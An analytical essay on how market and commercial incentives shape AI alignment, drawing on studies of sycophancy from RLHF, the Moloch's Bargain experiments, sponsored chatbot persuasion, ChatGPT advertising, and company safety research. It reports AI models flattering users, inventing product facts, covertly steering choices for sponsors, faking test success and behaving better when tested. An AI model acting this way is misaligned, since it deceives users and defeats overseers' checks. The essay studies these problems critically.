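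A company may earn more from an extra dollar spent on alignment research than from one spent on making models faster, cheaper or more capable. A sceptic can reply that those improvements sell well, but companies have already worked on them intensively. The case for alignment is plausible for instruction-following and honest reporting of results, but much less so for interpretability or for research on whether a model might deceive its developer in some future situation, since few customers are asking for either.

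How much misalignment holds back sales is a separate question. A business may turn an agent down because it is expensive, hard to connect to existing software or not good enough at the job, and a buyer who calls an agent "unreliable" can mean any of these. The best evidence would come from buyers who rejected an agent because it cheated or exceeded its instructions, or from contracts that made the seller pay when an agent did so. Claims from companies that sell reliability tools are much weaker evidence.

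More reliable work also doesn't guarantee better behaviour in general. A company choosing an agent for its help desk would notice that a more capable model completed more tasks, but would probably never see the blackmail and leaking that Wang and colleagues tested for.

### Competition between misaligned providers

The argument so far assumes that companies can produce a well-aligned system if customers will pay for one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a user can sometimes do almost as well when every provider is misaligned, as long as they are misaligned in different ways.

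A doctor might consult several AI systems, each owned by a different drug company, about treatments. Every company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drugs, so the doctor can't fully trust any of the systems. But a bias towards one company's drug is a bias against its rivals' drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out, and the average of the companies' interests matches the doctor's.

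In the general model, a user chooses an action a without knowing the true state of the world y, such as which disease a patient has. The user's payoff is u(a, y) and provider i's payoff is Uᵢ(a, y), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The providers have information that the user lacks. Each provider first commits to a policy for how its system will respond to the user, much as a company does when it releases a finished model. The user sees all the policies, talks to the systems and then picks the action that looks best. The providers anticipate this and choose their policies to increase their own payoffs.

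The central assumption is *approximate market alignment*. It requires some set of weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and some constant c, such that for every action and every state

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

Some weighted average of the providers' interests is always within ε of the user's interests, apart from a constant, and nobody needs to know the weights.

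The theorem shows that in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider could do better by changing only its own policy, the user's expected payoff is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned provider would deliver. With ε = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.1. This version requires that an aligned provider could tell the user enough to identify the best action. The requirement disappears if the user evaluates all the systems and then uses only the best one, as an employer might before signing a contract. Collina and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for users who don't always pick the action that looks best.

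Their two-provider example is a trial. A judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who both know whether the defendant is guilty. The judge knows only that the probability of guilt is two thirds, and acquits if the evidence is evenly balanced. (The payoffs go above 1, but the scale makes no difference to the argument.)

| Verdict and truth | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
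| Convicts a guilty person | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convicts an innocent person | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquits a guilty person | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquits an innocent person | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence always prefers an acquittal, yet their payoffs add up to the judge's in every row.

Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor says "guilty" every time, which gives the judge no information, but a judge who heard nothing else would convict anyway. The defence says "innocent" whenever that is true and in half the cases where the defendant is guilty. A claim of innocence is then exactly as likely to be false as true, which is the most the defence can lie and still have the judge acquit. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, no better than convicting everyone without listening.

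A prosecutor who takes the defence into account can do better by always telling the truth. At present the prosecutor's average payoff is 2/3, since half the guilty go free. Honesty would raise it to 4/3 and lower the defence's payoff from 1 to 2/3. The prosecutor therefore has a selfish reason to be honest, and that honesty would also raise the judge's payoff to 2, the highest possible.

The proof of the theorem generalises this. If the user is doing badly, switching to the policy of a perfectly aligned provider would raise the weighted average of the providers' payoffs. At least one provider would therefore gain by switching, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. Because the providers' interests match the user's only imperfectly, the comparison can be off by ε before the switch and by ε after it, which gives the 2ε.

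### Testing the assumption

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect systems can match a user better than any one of them. They had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, score 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person relying on intuition, and treated its scores as the user's values. They then created 100 slightly different "providers" by rewording the instructions. The best weighted mixture's mean squared error was about 52% lower than the best single provider's.

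A second test used real people's average film ratings as the target and another 100 versions of the language model as providers. The best mixture cut the error by 71%, or by 75% if the weights didn't have to add up to 1. Averaging all the providers equally did worse than picking the best one, so the choice of weights matters. Another comparison matched individual Americans' survey answers against those of nine language models, and a mixture usually came closer to a person's answers than any single model did.

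These experiments only partly support the assumption. In the first one, the user and all the providers were the same model with reworded instructions, whereas real companies differ in what they want. The researchers also measured average error, while ε in the theorem is the largest error for any action in any state. A mixture with a low average error could still be badly wrong about one dangerous action.

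In a separate set of simulations, five or six providers competed for a single user, with payoffs from two invented tables and one based on film ratings. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts and often better. Adding a second provider usually improved the user's outcome significantly, which is encouraging for a market with only a few leading companies.

The number of companies matters more if their misalignment comes from random mistakes in training. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many independent companies are enough for the mistakes to average out. With ten possible actions, ten possible states, ε = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the answer is 415. Fewer may be enough, since the formula assumes equal weights and covers the worst case. But it also assumes independent mistakes, and companies that train on similar data with similar methods will tend to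 make similar mistakes.

A bias that every provider shares is a more serious problem, because no weighting can cancel it. Suppose each provider's payoff equals the user's, plus 0.3 whenever the user decides to keep chatting. Every weighted average of the providers' payoffs then includes the same extra 0.3. The best choice of c reduces ε to 0.15, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.3, which is the size of the original bias.

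Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. It assumes that users draw correct conclusions from everything the systems tell them, and that providers reach an equilibrium that is hard even to compute. It also assumes that each system follows a fixed policy, which doesn't really fit an AI system that keeps adapting to a user over months. The providers in the model care only about what the user does, and earn nothing from being chosen. Paying the chosen provider a fee would, if anything, strengthen the pressure to serve the user well.

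### Defects that buyers can't see

The user in the theorem knows how every system will behave, whereas real customers know only what they saw in a demonstration, a trial period and perhaps some published test scores. The economist George Akerlof explained in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) what can happen when sellers know more than buyers about quality. His main example was used cars, where a bad car is a "lemon".

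Suppose a carefully aligned agent is worth $100 to a customer and costs $80 to supply, while a careless one is worth $40 and costs $20. If customers could tell them apart, both would sell. If they can't, and they believe half the agents are careful, they will pay at most the average value, $70. The careful developer can't cover its costs, so it leaves the market or becomes less careful. Customers then learn to expect careless agents and pay no more than $40. In this example, careful agents survive only if customers believe at least two thirds of agents are careful.

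Akerlof also described remedies, including guarantees and brand names. A developer with a reputation to lose may be careful even when customers can't check its work. Reputation works best against failures that are common enough for customers to notice. If an agent goes wrong in one task out of 20, a customer who tries it on 100 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing a failure. If it goes wrong once in 10,000 tasks, the chance is about 1%. Careful testing won't help much if the model recognises the test and behaves better during it. Guarantees, like liability, are limited by how much the company can pay.

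AI also differs from the used-car market because the developer may not know about the defect. A used-car dealer has usually inspected the car, but nobody can yet inspect a large model and list everything it might do. Alignment research could supply that knowledge, but a company may prefer not to look for hidden defects if customers can't tell whether it has. It would have to pay for the search, and then either repair what it found or sell a product it knew to be faulty.

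### Harms outside the sale

Even a perfectly informed customer pays only for what they care about. The competition theorem covers only the user's payoff, so its conclusion that the market should serve users well also applies to a fraudster who consults several AI systems. Most customers aren't fraudsters, but even an honest business has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers unless harming them would bring legal liability or bad publicity.

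InstructGPT shows how better service to the customer can mean more harm to others. The researchers gave models the beginnings of sentences, some of them offensive, and used software to score how toxic the continuations were, from 0 to 1. These are the average scores for the largest models:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
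| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was better at producing both polite and offensive text when users asked for it. OpenAI acknowledged that following instructions might make the models easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem. In the meantime, it relied on content filters, monitoring and a review of customers' applications before they went live. Customers who wanted offensive text had little reason to pay extra for these safeguards.

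The contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers couldn't fill this gap. The researchers initially asked them whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. A preference between two answers contains very little information about people who will never see either one.

Buyers sometimes want a harmful trait, such as flattery or the ability to keep people on a business's platform. In the toxicity tests, the model that had learned only from human demonstrations was the least toxic, but contractors also liked its answers least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this may be because its answers were short or garbled, so the result is only weak evidence that contractors preferred toxicity. Still, it shows that a developer who picks the most popular model won't necessarily get the least harmful one.

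### Which failures a market would correct

Whether the market corrects a failure depends mainly on whether the buyer can see it, suffers from it and wants it gone.

| Failure | Can the buyer see it? | Who is harmed? | Likely effect of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring instructions or inventing facts in a summary | Usually | The buyer | Corrects it |
| Deleting files or exceeding permissions | Yes, once it has happened | The buyer | Corrects it after some losses |
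| Faking success on a software test | Only with further checks | The buyer and its customers | Corrects the obvious cases |
| Misbehaving only in rare situations | Hardly ever in advance | Anyone | Mostly leaves it |
| Helping a user harm somebody else | Yes, and the user wants it | Other people | Leaves it or makes it worse |
| Keeping people hooked against their interests | A business buyer can | The people using the product | May reward it |

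Of these problems, faked success is the one the market is hardest to judge on. Customers punish the fakes they discover, so a developer has a commercial reason to train its agents until customers stop complaining. The complaints could stop because the agents have become honest or because they have become better at hiding their tricks, and sales figures would look the same either way. Telling the two apart takes interpretability work or tests that the agents don't recognise as tests. A company that publishes a good test of this sort helps all customers choose better agents, but it also exposes its own product to the test and gives its rivals the method for free.

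## The case that deployment incentives are part of the alignment problem

A company that trains its agents until customers stop complaining is using complaints as a training signal, so the training doesn't correct problems that customers fail to notice. Other business goals can shape a model in much the same way. If they do, researchers who study training methods but ignore business goals are leaving out one of the causes of misalignment.

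Even a company that took alignment research seriously could end up with a badly behaved model if its commercial goals had shaped the feedback used in training. This is a separate worry from companies ignoring the research or paying only for the convenient parts.

### From business goal to model behaviour

Suppose a company wants more revenue from its chatbot. Revenue changes slowly and for many reasons, so the company tracks a faster-moving engagement metric, such as how many people return each day, along with how often they press thumbs-up. It uses conversations and these reactions to train a reward model or supplement its existing rewards. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. At every step the company replaces something it wants with something it can measure, so an answer can score well without serving the original goal.

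The last step can greatly magnify a small bias. Suppose users who show the chatbot a business plan prefer praise to an accurate criticism 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the two answers' scores then differ by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If these are the only possible answers and training fully maximises the RLHF objective, with its penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, then

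new odds of praise = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

If the starting model praised the plan 20% of the time, the trained model would praise it 27% of the time at β = 1, 36% at β = 0.5 and 94% at β = 0.1. These figures are invented, and real training stops short of the maximum. Still, users who only mildly prefer flattery can end up with a chatbot that rarely criticises them. Giving user approval more weight among the reward signals has the same effect as lowering β.

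Business goals can also affect a model's behaviour without entering the reward. If a company tries several candidate models on its users and releases the one with the best usage figures, it selects for whatever raised those figures. A favourable A/B test helped OpenAI's flattering update reach the public in April 2025. A company can also put a business goal in the model's standing instructions without further training, for example by telling it to favour a sponsor's products.

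This path depends on people rewarding answers that are bad for them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that people regularly do. When asked in the abstract, people say they want accuracy and honesty, but in conversation they tend to reward agreement over correction, especially when a correction threatens their identity, status or existing beliefs. Kazeev and Phan cite earlier research showing that models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are wrong. Paid raters don't solve the problem, because those who lack expertise judge quality by length, fluency and confidence. This is a position paper that relies on other people's experiments, and it doesn't measure how strong the preference for flattery is, though the example above shows that even a weak one can be enough.

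### Whose goals count

Whether a flattering chatbot is misaligned depends on whose goals it is supposed to serve. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. The two differ when pursuing the operator's goals creates externalities. For example, a system that manipulates consumers into buying things on false pretexts may be perfectly aligned with the business that runs it.

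In their example, a man named Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and changes nothing, the same software is doing what its operator wants, and social alignment has failed.

If a company wants its chatbot to give good advice but the chatbot flatters users instead, the company has a technical problem that its researchers can work on with its full support. Once the company learns that flattery brings users back and decides to keep it, researchers who try to remove it are working against their employer's goal. To tell these situations apart, someone would need to know what the company had learned and what it did next, because examining the model would not show the difference.

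Society's goals are harder to specify than Mark's. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that no general method can combine individuals' preferences into a complete and consistent ranking unless one person dictates it. They therefore require a socially aligned system to respect only the comparisons on which people broadly agree. Where society is truly divided, its preferences give the system no guidance. By that standard, a chatbot that lies to sell a product is clearly misaligned, but it is much less clear how much a chatbot should comfort a lonely user who would rather talk to it than to friends.

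Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and note that these may be different parties, which is usually the case with commercial models. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied how buying access to a model for help with decisions affects a business. He tested versions of GPT and Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, on 20 decisions with two options each. After alignment training, Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. In a separate ranking task, the training also changed which stakeholders the model prioritized. Customers can change the prompt but not the training, so they take on some of the developer's priorities when they use the model.

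Better direct alignment can even make the social problem worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that a very powerful system that reliably obeyed its operators would give them enormous power, including the power to do terrible things. They consider disobedient systems catastrophically dangerous too. They think many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but that some methods could avoid doing so.

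### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on commercial rewards. The title refers to a 2014 essay, "Meditations on Moloch", and El and Zou use it to mean competitive success that reduces alignment.

The experiment used three simulated markets. In the sales market, a model wrote pitches for electronics from real Amazon product descriptions. In the election market, it wrote campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates. In the social media market, it wrote posts about news articles. Each market had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The audience was 20 invented people with different biographies, all played by GPT-4o mini. Each person read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked one of the messages.

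El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes competing messages about the same item, and the researchers keep the one that most of the audience prefers, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it. They discard the loser and train the model to make the winning text more likely:

loss = −log π(winning text | item)

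Their second method, text feedback, adds a term for each audience member. The model also learns to predict what all 20 people thought about the two messages, so it can pick up which parts of a pitch worked.

The researchers then had each trained model compete against its untrained version. The figures below are the trained model's win rate minus the 50% expected from an even match, in percentage points. They don't measure growth in sales or votes.

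| Market | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.1 | +0.5 | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| Elections | +2.4 | +3.0 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Social media | +5.4 | +7.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 |

To look for harm, El and Zou gave each message and its source to GPT-4o and asked whether the message was a problem. These are the percentages of messages that it flagged, averaged over three runs:

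| Harm | Qwen: before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Llama: before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
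| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The harms were often small changes to the facts. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported 78 to 80. The models did this even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful and keep to the source.

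The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and neater than it was. El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from training Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from training it with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deception rose only 5.7%, less than the variation between repeated runs of the test.

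Harm didn't always rise with success, either. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but won only slightly more sales contests. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. El and Zou also didn't fine-tune a comparison model on messages the audience hadn't chosen, so some of the harm may come from fine-tuning a small model on its own writing, regardless of what the audience preferred.

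The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with lists of traits such as age, education and income, the models again won more contests. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation was flat on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou checked one result on real people by showing them pairs of product descriptions, one from Llama after text feedback and one from the untrained version, and asking which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the result in simulation. The persuasion therefore carried over to real people, but the test doesn't show that a model trained on real customers would become equally deceptive. Real customers may know that a claim is false, and a buyer who receives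 a plastic watch case can send it back and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that such corrections might reduce the problem. Corrections would help less with campaign statements, because a misled voter can't reverse a vote the way a buyer can return a product.

So the experiment is decent evidence that rewarding popularity can make a model less honest without anyone intending it, but only weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a commercial product.

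### When the operator is paid to steer the user

Advertising makes the conflict between operator and user explicit. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models in situations where a company's interests clashed with a user's. In one, the instructions gently encouraged the model to promote a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a replication, reports that most of the models recommended the expensive flight. According to a secondhand account on the marketing site Goodie, 18 of the 23 recommended it more than half the time, with rates from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. If those figures are right, the same instructions affect different companies' models very differently, so a developer's training choices can protect users to some extent.

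Users can also protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four prompts that an ordinary user could add to a request. The best of them cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. But only a user who suspects that recommendations may be sponsored will think to add such a prompt.

Few people do suspect anything, judging by the experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to keep. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

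| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

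The last column shows the average share of the books people named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. In the plain persuasion condition, only 22% of people noticed any bias.

Putting sponsored books first made little difference to how often people chose them. When the model tried to persuade people, they chose sponsored books nearly three times as often as people using search. Warnings and labels lowered that rate, but the drop was small enough to be chance. Telling the model to hide its intentions made it less persuasive but harder to catch. The five models didn't differ significantly within any of the conditions.

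It is less certain whether the participants lost out. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. When Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in exchange for the book, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the conditions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes this result, which limits what the study can show about harm. However, when the researchers revealed the promotion, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion condition. People in all the chatbot conditions were more satisfied with the experience than people who used search, but no more confident that the book suited them. A company comparing the persuasive chatbot with its old search page in an A/B test would therefore see more satisfied customers and far more sponsored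 sales, and no sign of a problem.

Five models skilfully carried out the operator's instruction, so direct alignment, in Korinek and Balwit's terms, worked very well here. Research that makes models better at following an operator's instructions would, if anything, strengthen this kind of persuasion, unless the models also learn which instructions to refuse.

Labels will be even less useful when there is no product to label. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers a question about constant tiredness by discussing vitamin deficiencies instead of sleep and exercise, because a supplement maker has paid for that emphasis. The answer needn't mention a brand or contain a false statement.

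### The dispute over advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig resigned that week after two years as a researcher there, working on how the company built and priced its models and on early safety policies. SiliconANGLE reported her resignation in *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained her reasons in an essay for The New York Times, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

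Hitzig objects to building advertising on an archive of private confessions, though she doesn't consider advertising itself immoral and accepts that AI is expensive to run. People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. Advertising based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand.

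She says OpenAI promises to label ads clearly, put them at the bottom of answers and keep them from influencing what the model writes. Its principles also rule out optimising for engagement solely to earn more from advertising. She expects the first ads to follow these rules but doubts that later ones will, because the company is creating a strong incentive to override them. She cites Facebook as a precedent. It promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then gradually dropped those commitments as advertising came to reward engagement.

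Her most serious claim about ChatGPT itself is also the least certain. She cites reporting that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, and infers that it "likely" does so by making the model more flattering. The claim also concerns a period before the ads, which suggests that advertising isn't the only source of the pressure, since any subscription business wants its customers to return. But ads do change the financial incentive. An extra hour of chat from a subscriber on a flat fee uses computing power and brings in no more revenue, while the same hour from someone who sees ads produces income.

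A company could keep a promise that ads won't influence answers and still train the model to prolong conversations, because longer conversations have room for more ads. The rule on engagement addresses this gap, but Hitzig describes it as forbidding only one motive, so a company that wanted more engagement for several reasons could say it was complying.

The boundary between answer and ad may not last either. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, as suggesting that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions directly. Such an ad would have much in common with the persuasive chatbots that Salvi and colleagues tested.

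There is a case for the ads, since the best subscriptions cost $200 to $250 a month and Hitzig worries about access as well as manipulation. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how AI companies combine ads and subscriptions, includes the same trade-off. A tighter limit on ads reduces the damage they do to answers, but it also leaves less money to spend on the answers' quality. Hitzig's proposals try to keep access broad without relying on the company to regulate itself. Businesses that replace workers with AI could pay a surcharge that subsidises everyone else. If OpenAI does run ads, she wants a board that includes independent experts and users' representatives to have binding authority over how the company uses conversations. Users could also place their data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests.

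### From one company to the whole economy

Some researchers think the incentives problem is much bigger than any one product. The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this argument in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, whose work concentrates on intent alignment. Critch expects very large technology companies to try hard to make their systems do what they want, because the structure of the economy strongly encourages it. He therefore thinks a new researcher who worries about human extinction would add more by studying how many AI systems, companies and other interested parties interact, because those interactions will strongly affect what companies want from their AI. Critch said that companies still needed people like Christiano, and he wasn't asking alignment researchers to change fields.

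Christiano replied that very few people were working on alignment at the time, so each one made a large proportional difference. A field can't expand overnight, and AI may progress too quickly for companies to solve the problem at the last moment. He also doubted that commercial incentives would lead companies to a safe level of alignment, because for many purposes customers and directors will be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that appears to do a good job and passes the best audits humans can understand.

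Critch and Christiano disagree less about markets than about what a well-motivated company can achieve. Critch expects such companies to mostly get systems that do what they want, and worries about what they will want. Christiano thinks they may fail to get such systems without noticing. The chatbots that sold books on command support Critch's worry. There is also some support for Christiano's in El and Zou's models, which became less truthful despite instructions to be truthful, though a simple comparison with the source was enough to reveal this.

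*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends Critch's concern to the economy, culture and government. It argues that these systems now serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of it for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which they get mostly by doing work that somebody needs.

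If AI does nearly all of that labour better and more cheaply, the connection weakens. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose out to those that hand decisions to AI. States funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but gradually lose their say over what the economy is for. In the worst version, they can't afford land, energy or food.

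This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. The argument also weakens the hope that customers will reward well-behaved AI, because ordinary customers can do so only while they have money to spend. But it is a chain of reasoning about a future economy and depends on AI replacing human work almost completely. Even then, redistribution could maintain people's spending power, although Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this alone would preserve people's influence.

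### Technical work and the case for leaving it to regulators

One technical response is to change what the reward measures. Kazeev and Phan want to grade advice by its results, such as whether the business survived, the patient recovered, or the couple made up. They would set the measure in advance, based on the user's own goal. This would remove the immediate reward for flattery, but results take months and depend on much besides the advice.

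A model trained only on outcomes could also learn to lie to people for their own good, since exaggerating a treatment's benefits may persuade a patient to keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan would therefore make honesty a constraint. The model would maximise the expected benefit to the user, but only over answers that it doesn't represent as false or misleading, and no amount of benefit would justify an exception. They admit that commerce limits how strict this can be, because users who want a sales pitch will abandon an assistant that lectures them. As a compromise, they would let the model write the pitch but not invent a testimonial.

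A second line of work is testing for manipulation. Salvi and colleagues' design is a useful template because it marks products as sponsored at random, which reveals how far a system moves people's choices even if no single sentence looks wrong. The design needs real participants, so it is slow and expensive. *Selective Elicitation* warns that simulated users are generally unreliable substitutes and that language models acting as judges have their own biases. El and Zou suggest running automated checks for deception during and after training. Their checks were mostly accurate when compared with human labels on 100 examples, but the one for unsafe encouragement missed four of the ten cases people identified.

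Developers can also write rules for themselves. A rule against maximising engagement is easier to enforce if it restricts the use of engagement data rather than the company's motives. An auditor can check whether time spent chatting is a reward signal or a factor in choosing between candidate models, but would find it much harder to establish why a company wanted people to chat for longer.

The obvious objection is that commercial incentives are a problem for regulators. Researchers can't overrule their company's decision to sell its users' attention, and calling that decision an alignment problem may wrongly suggest that a better algorithm would help. Korinek and Balwit partly agree. They think social alignment problems usually come from conflicts between individual and collective goals, which need laws and norms. Some of those laws exist. El and Zou point out that US consumer protection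 law already prohibits deceptive sales practices. A pitch that invents a silicone case could well break it. Companies can also respond to outside concern without new technology. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o mini because the data concerned elections, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

The objection is right about companies that know what their systems do and want it to continue. It is much weaker for companies that would prefer an honest model but get a flattering one because of how they measured success. Regulators also need technical work to know which rules are effective. For example, Salvi and colleagues found that more than half of the people who saw labels in a sponsored chatbot still picked a sponsored book, which suggests that mandatory labels are a weaker remedy than they would have seemed.

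Enforcing a rule that ads must not influence answers takes the same kind of work. An inspector could ask a chatbot the same thousands of questions with and without its advertising system and compare the answers, but this would miss any influence from training. Detecting that influence would require access to the reward signals and the records of how the company chose between models, which outsiders don't normally have.

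## Which safety problems companies choose to study

Outsiders rarely see a company's research plans, but they can count what its researchers publish. If commercial incentives shape the research, we would expect companies to publish much more on safety problems whose solutions improve a product or satisfy a regulator than on other safety problems.

### Topics and incentives in 80 papers

Delaney and colleagues looked for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with relevant words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and sorted them into 11 topics, choosing the best fit when a paper covered several. For each topic, they asked whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply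 with regulation or make its systems more useful.

| Topic | Papers | Share | What a company stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, including RLHF and debate | 31 | 39% | Much more helpful products, fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Easier hiring, possible clues to building better models |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% | Sales where mistakes are costly |
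| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Compliance, and evidence for claims of safety |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Little, and restraint may make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | More reliable products |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe) | 2 | 3% | Little in the near term |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Compliance with privacy law, fewer embarrassing leaks |
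| Model organisms (models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 1 | 1% | Little, with a risk of bad press and new rules |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | Agents that work together better |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 0 | 0% | The option of using models that nobody fully trusts |

The top and bottom of the table fit the incentives account well. RLHF makes a chatbot much more pleasant to use, and it works now. A model organism doesn't improve any product, and it can create legal trouble, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own experiments had shown the danger. When several companies' agents cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each company can expect to bear only a small share of the harm (s in the adoption condition) and has little reason to pay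 for prevention.

Commercial incentives don't explain interpretability research as well. Few customers notice it, and companies might even worry that progress would hasten laws requiring them to explain their systems' decisions. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than industry-wide incentives.

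Honesty, by contrast, has obvious commercial value but only three papers. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep such work secret because publishing it would help their rivals. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a commercial incentive can now explain both many papers and few. They also described the incentives in words without scoring them, so nobody can calculate how well the incentives predict the number of papers.

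Some of the counts are also doubtful. Commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the study had missed about half of his company's interpretability output. A co-author of the study replied that the missing papers had no matching keyword in the title and no link on the company's website. Adding the five papers Conmy listed would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 28% without changing the order of topics. Conmy also thought the human feedback category was very broad, which matters more for the headline figure of 39%.

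### What companies studied next

Delaney and colleagues expected company research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain scarce. They predicted somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

The earlier forecast about model organisms was too pessimistic for at least two of the companies. It included the possibility that Anthropic would continue this work against its incentives, and Anthropic did. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and had several teams try to discover it. The same year, OpenAI researchers published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studied why models trained to give wrong answers in one narrow area start misbehaving in others. The risk of bad publicity didn't stop either company, though two papers aren't enough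 to show that the topic's share of research has grown much.

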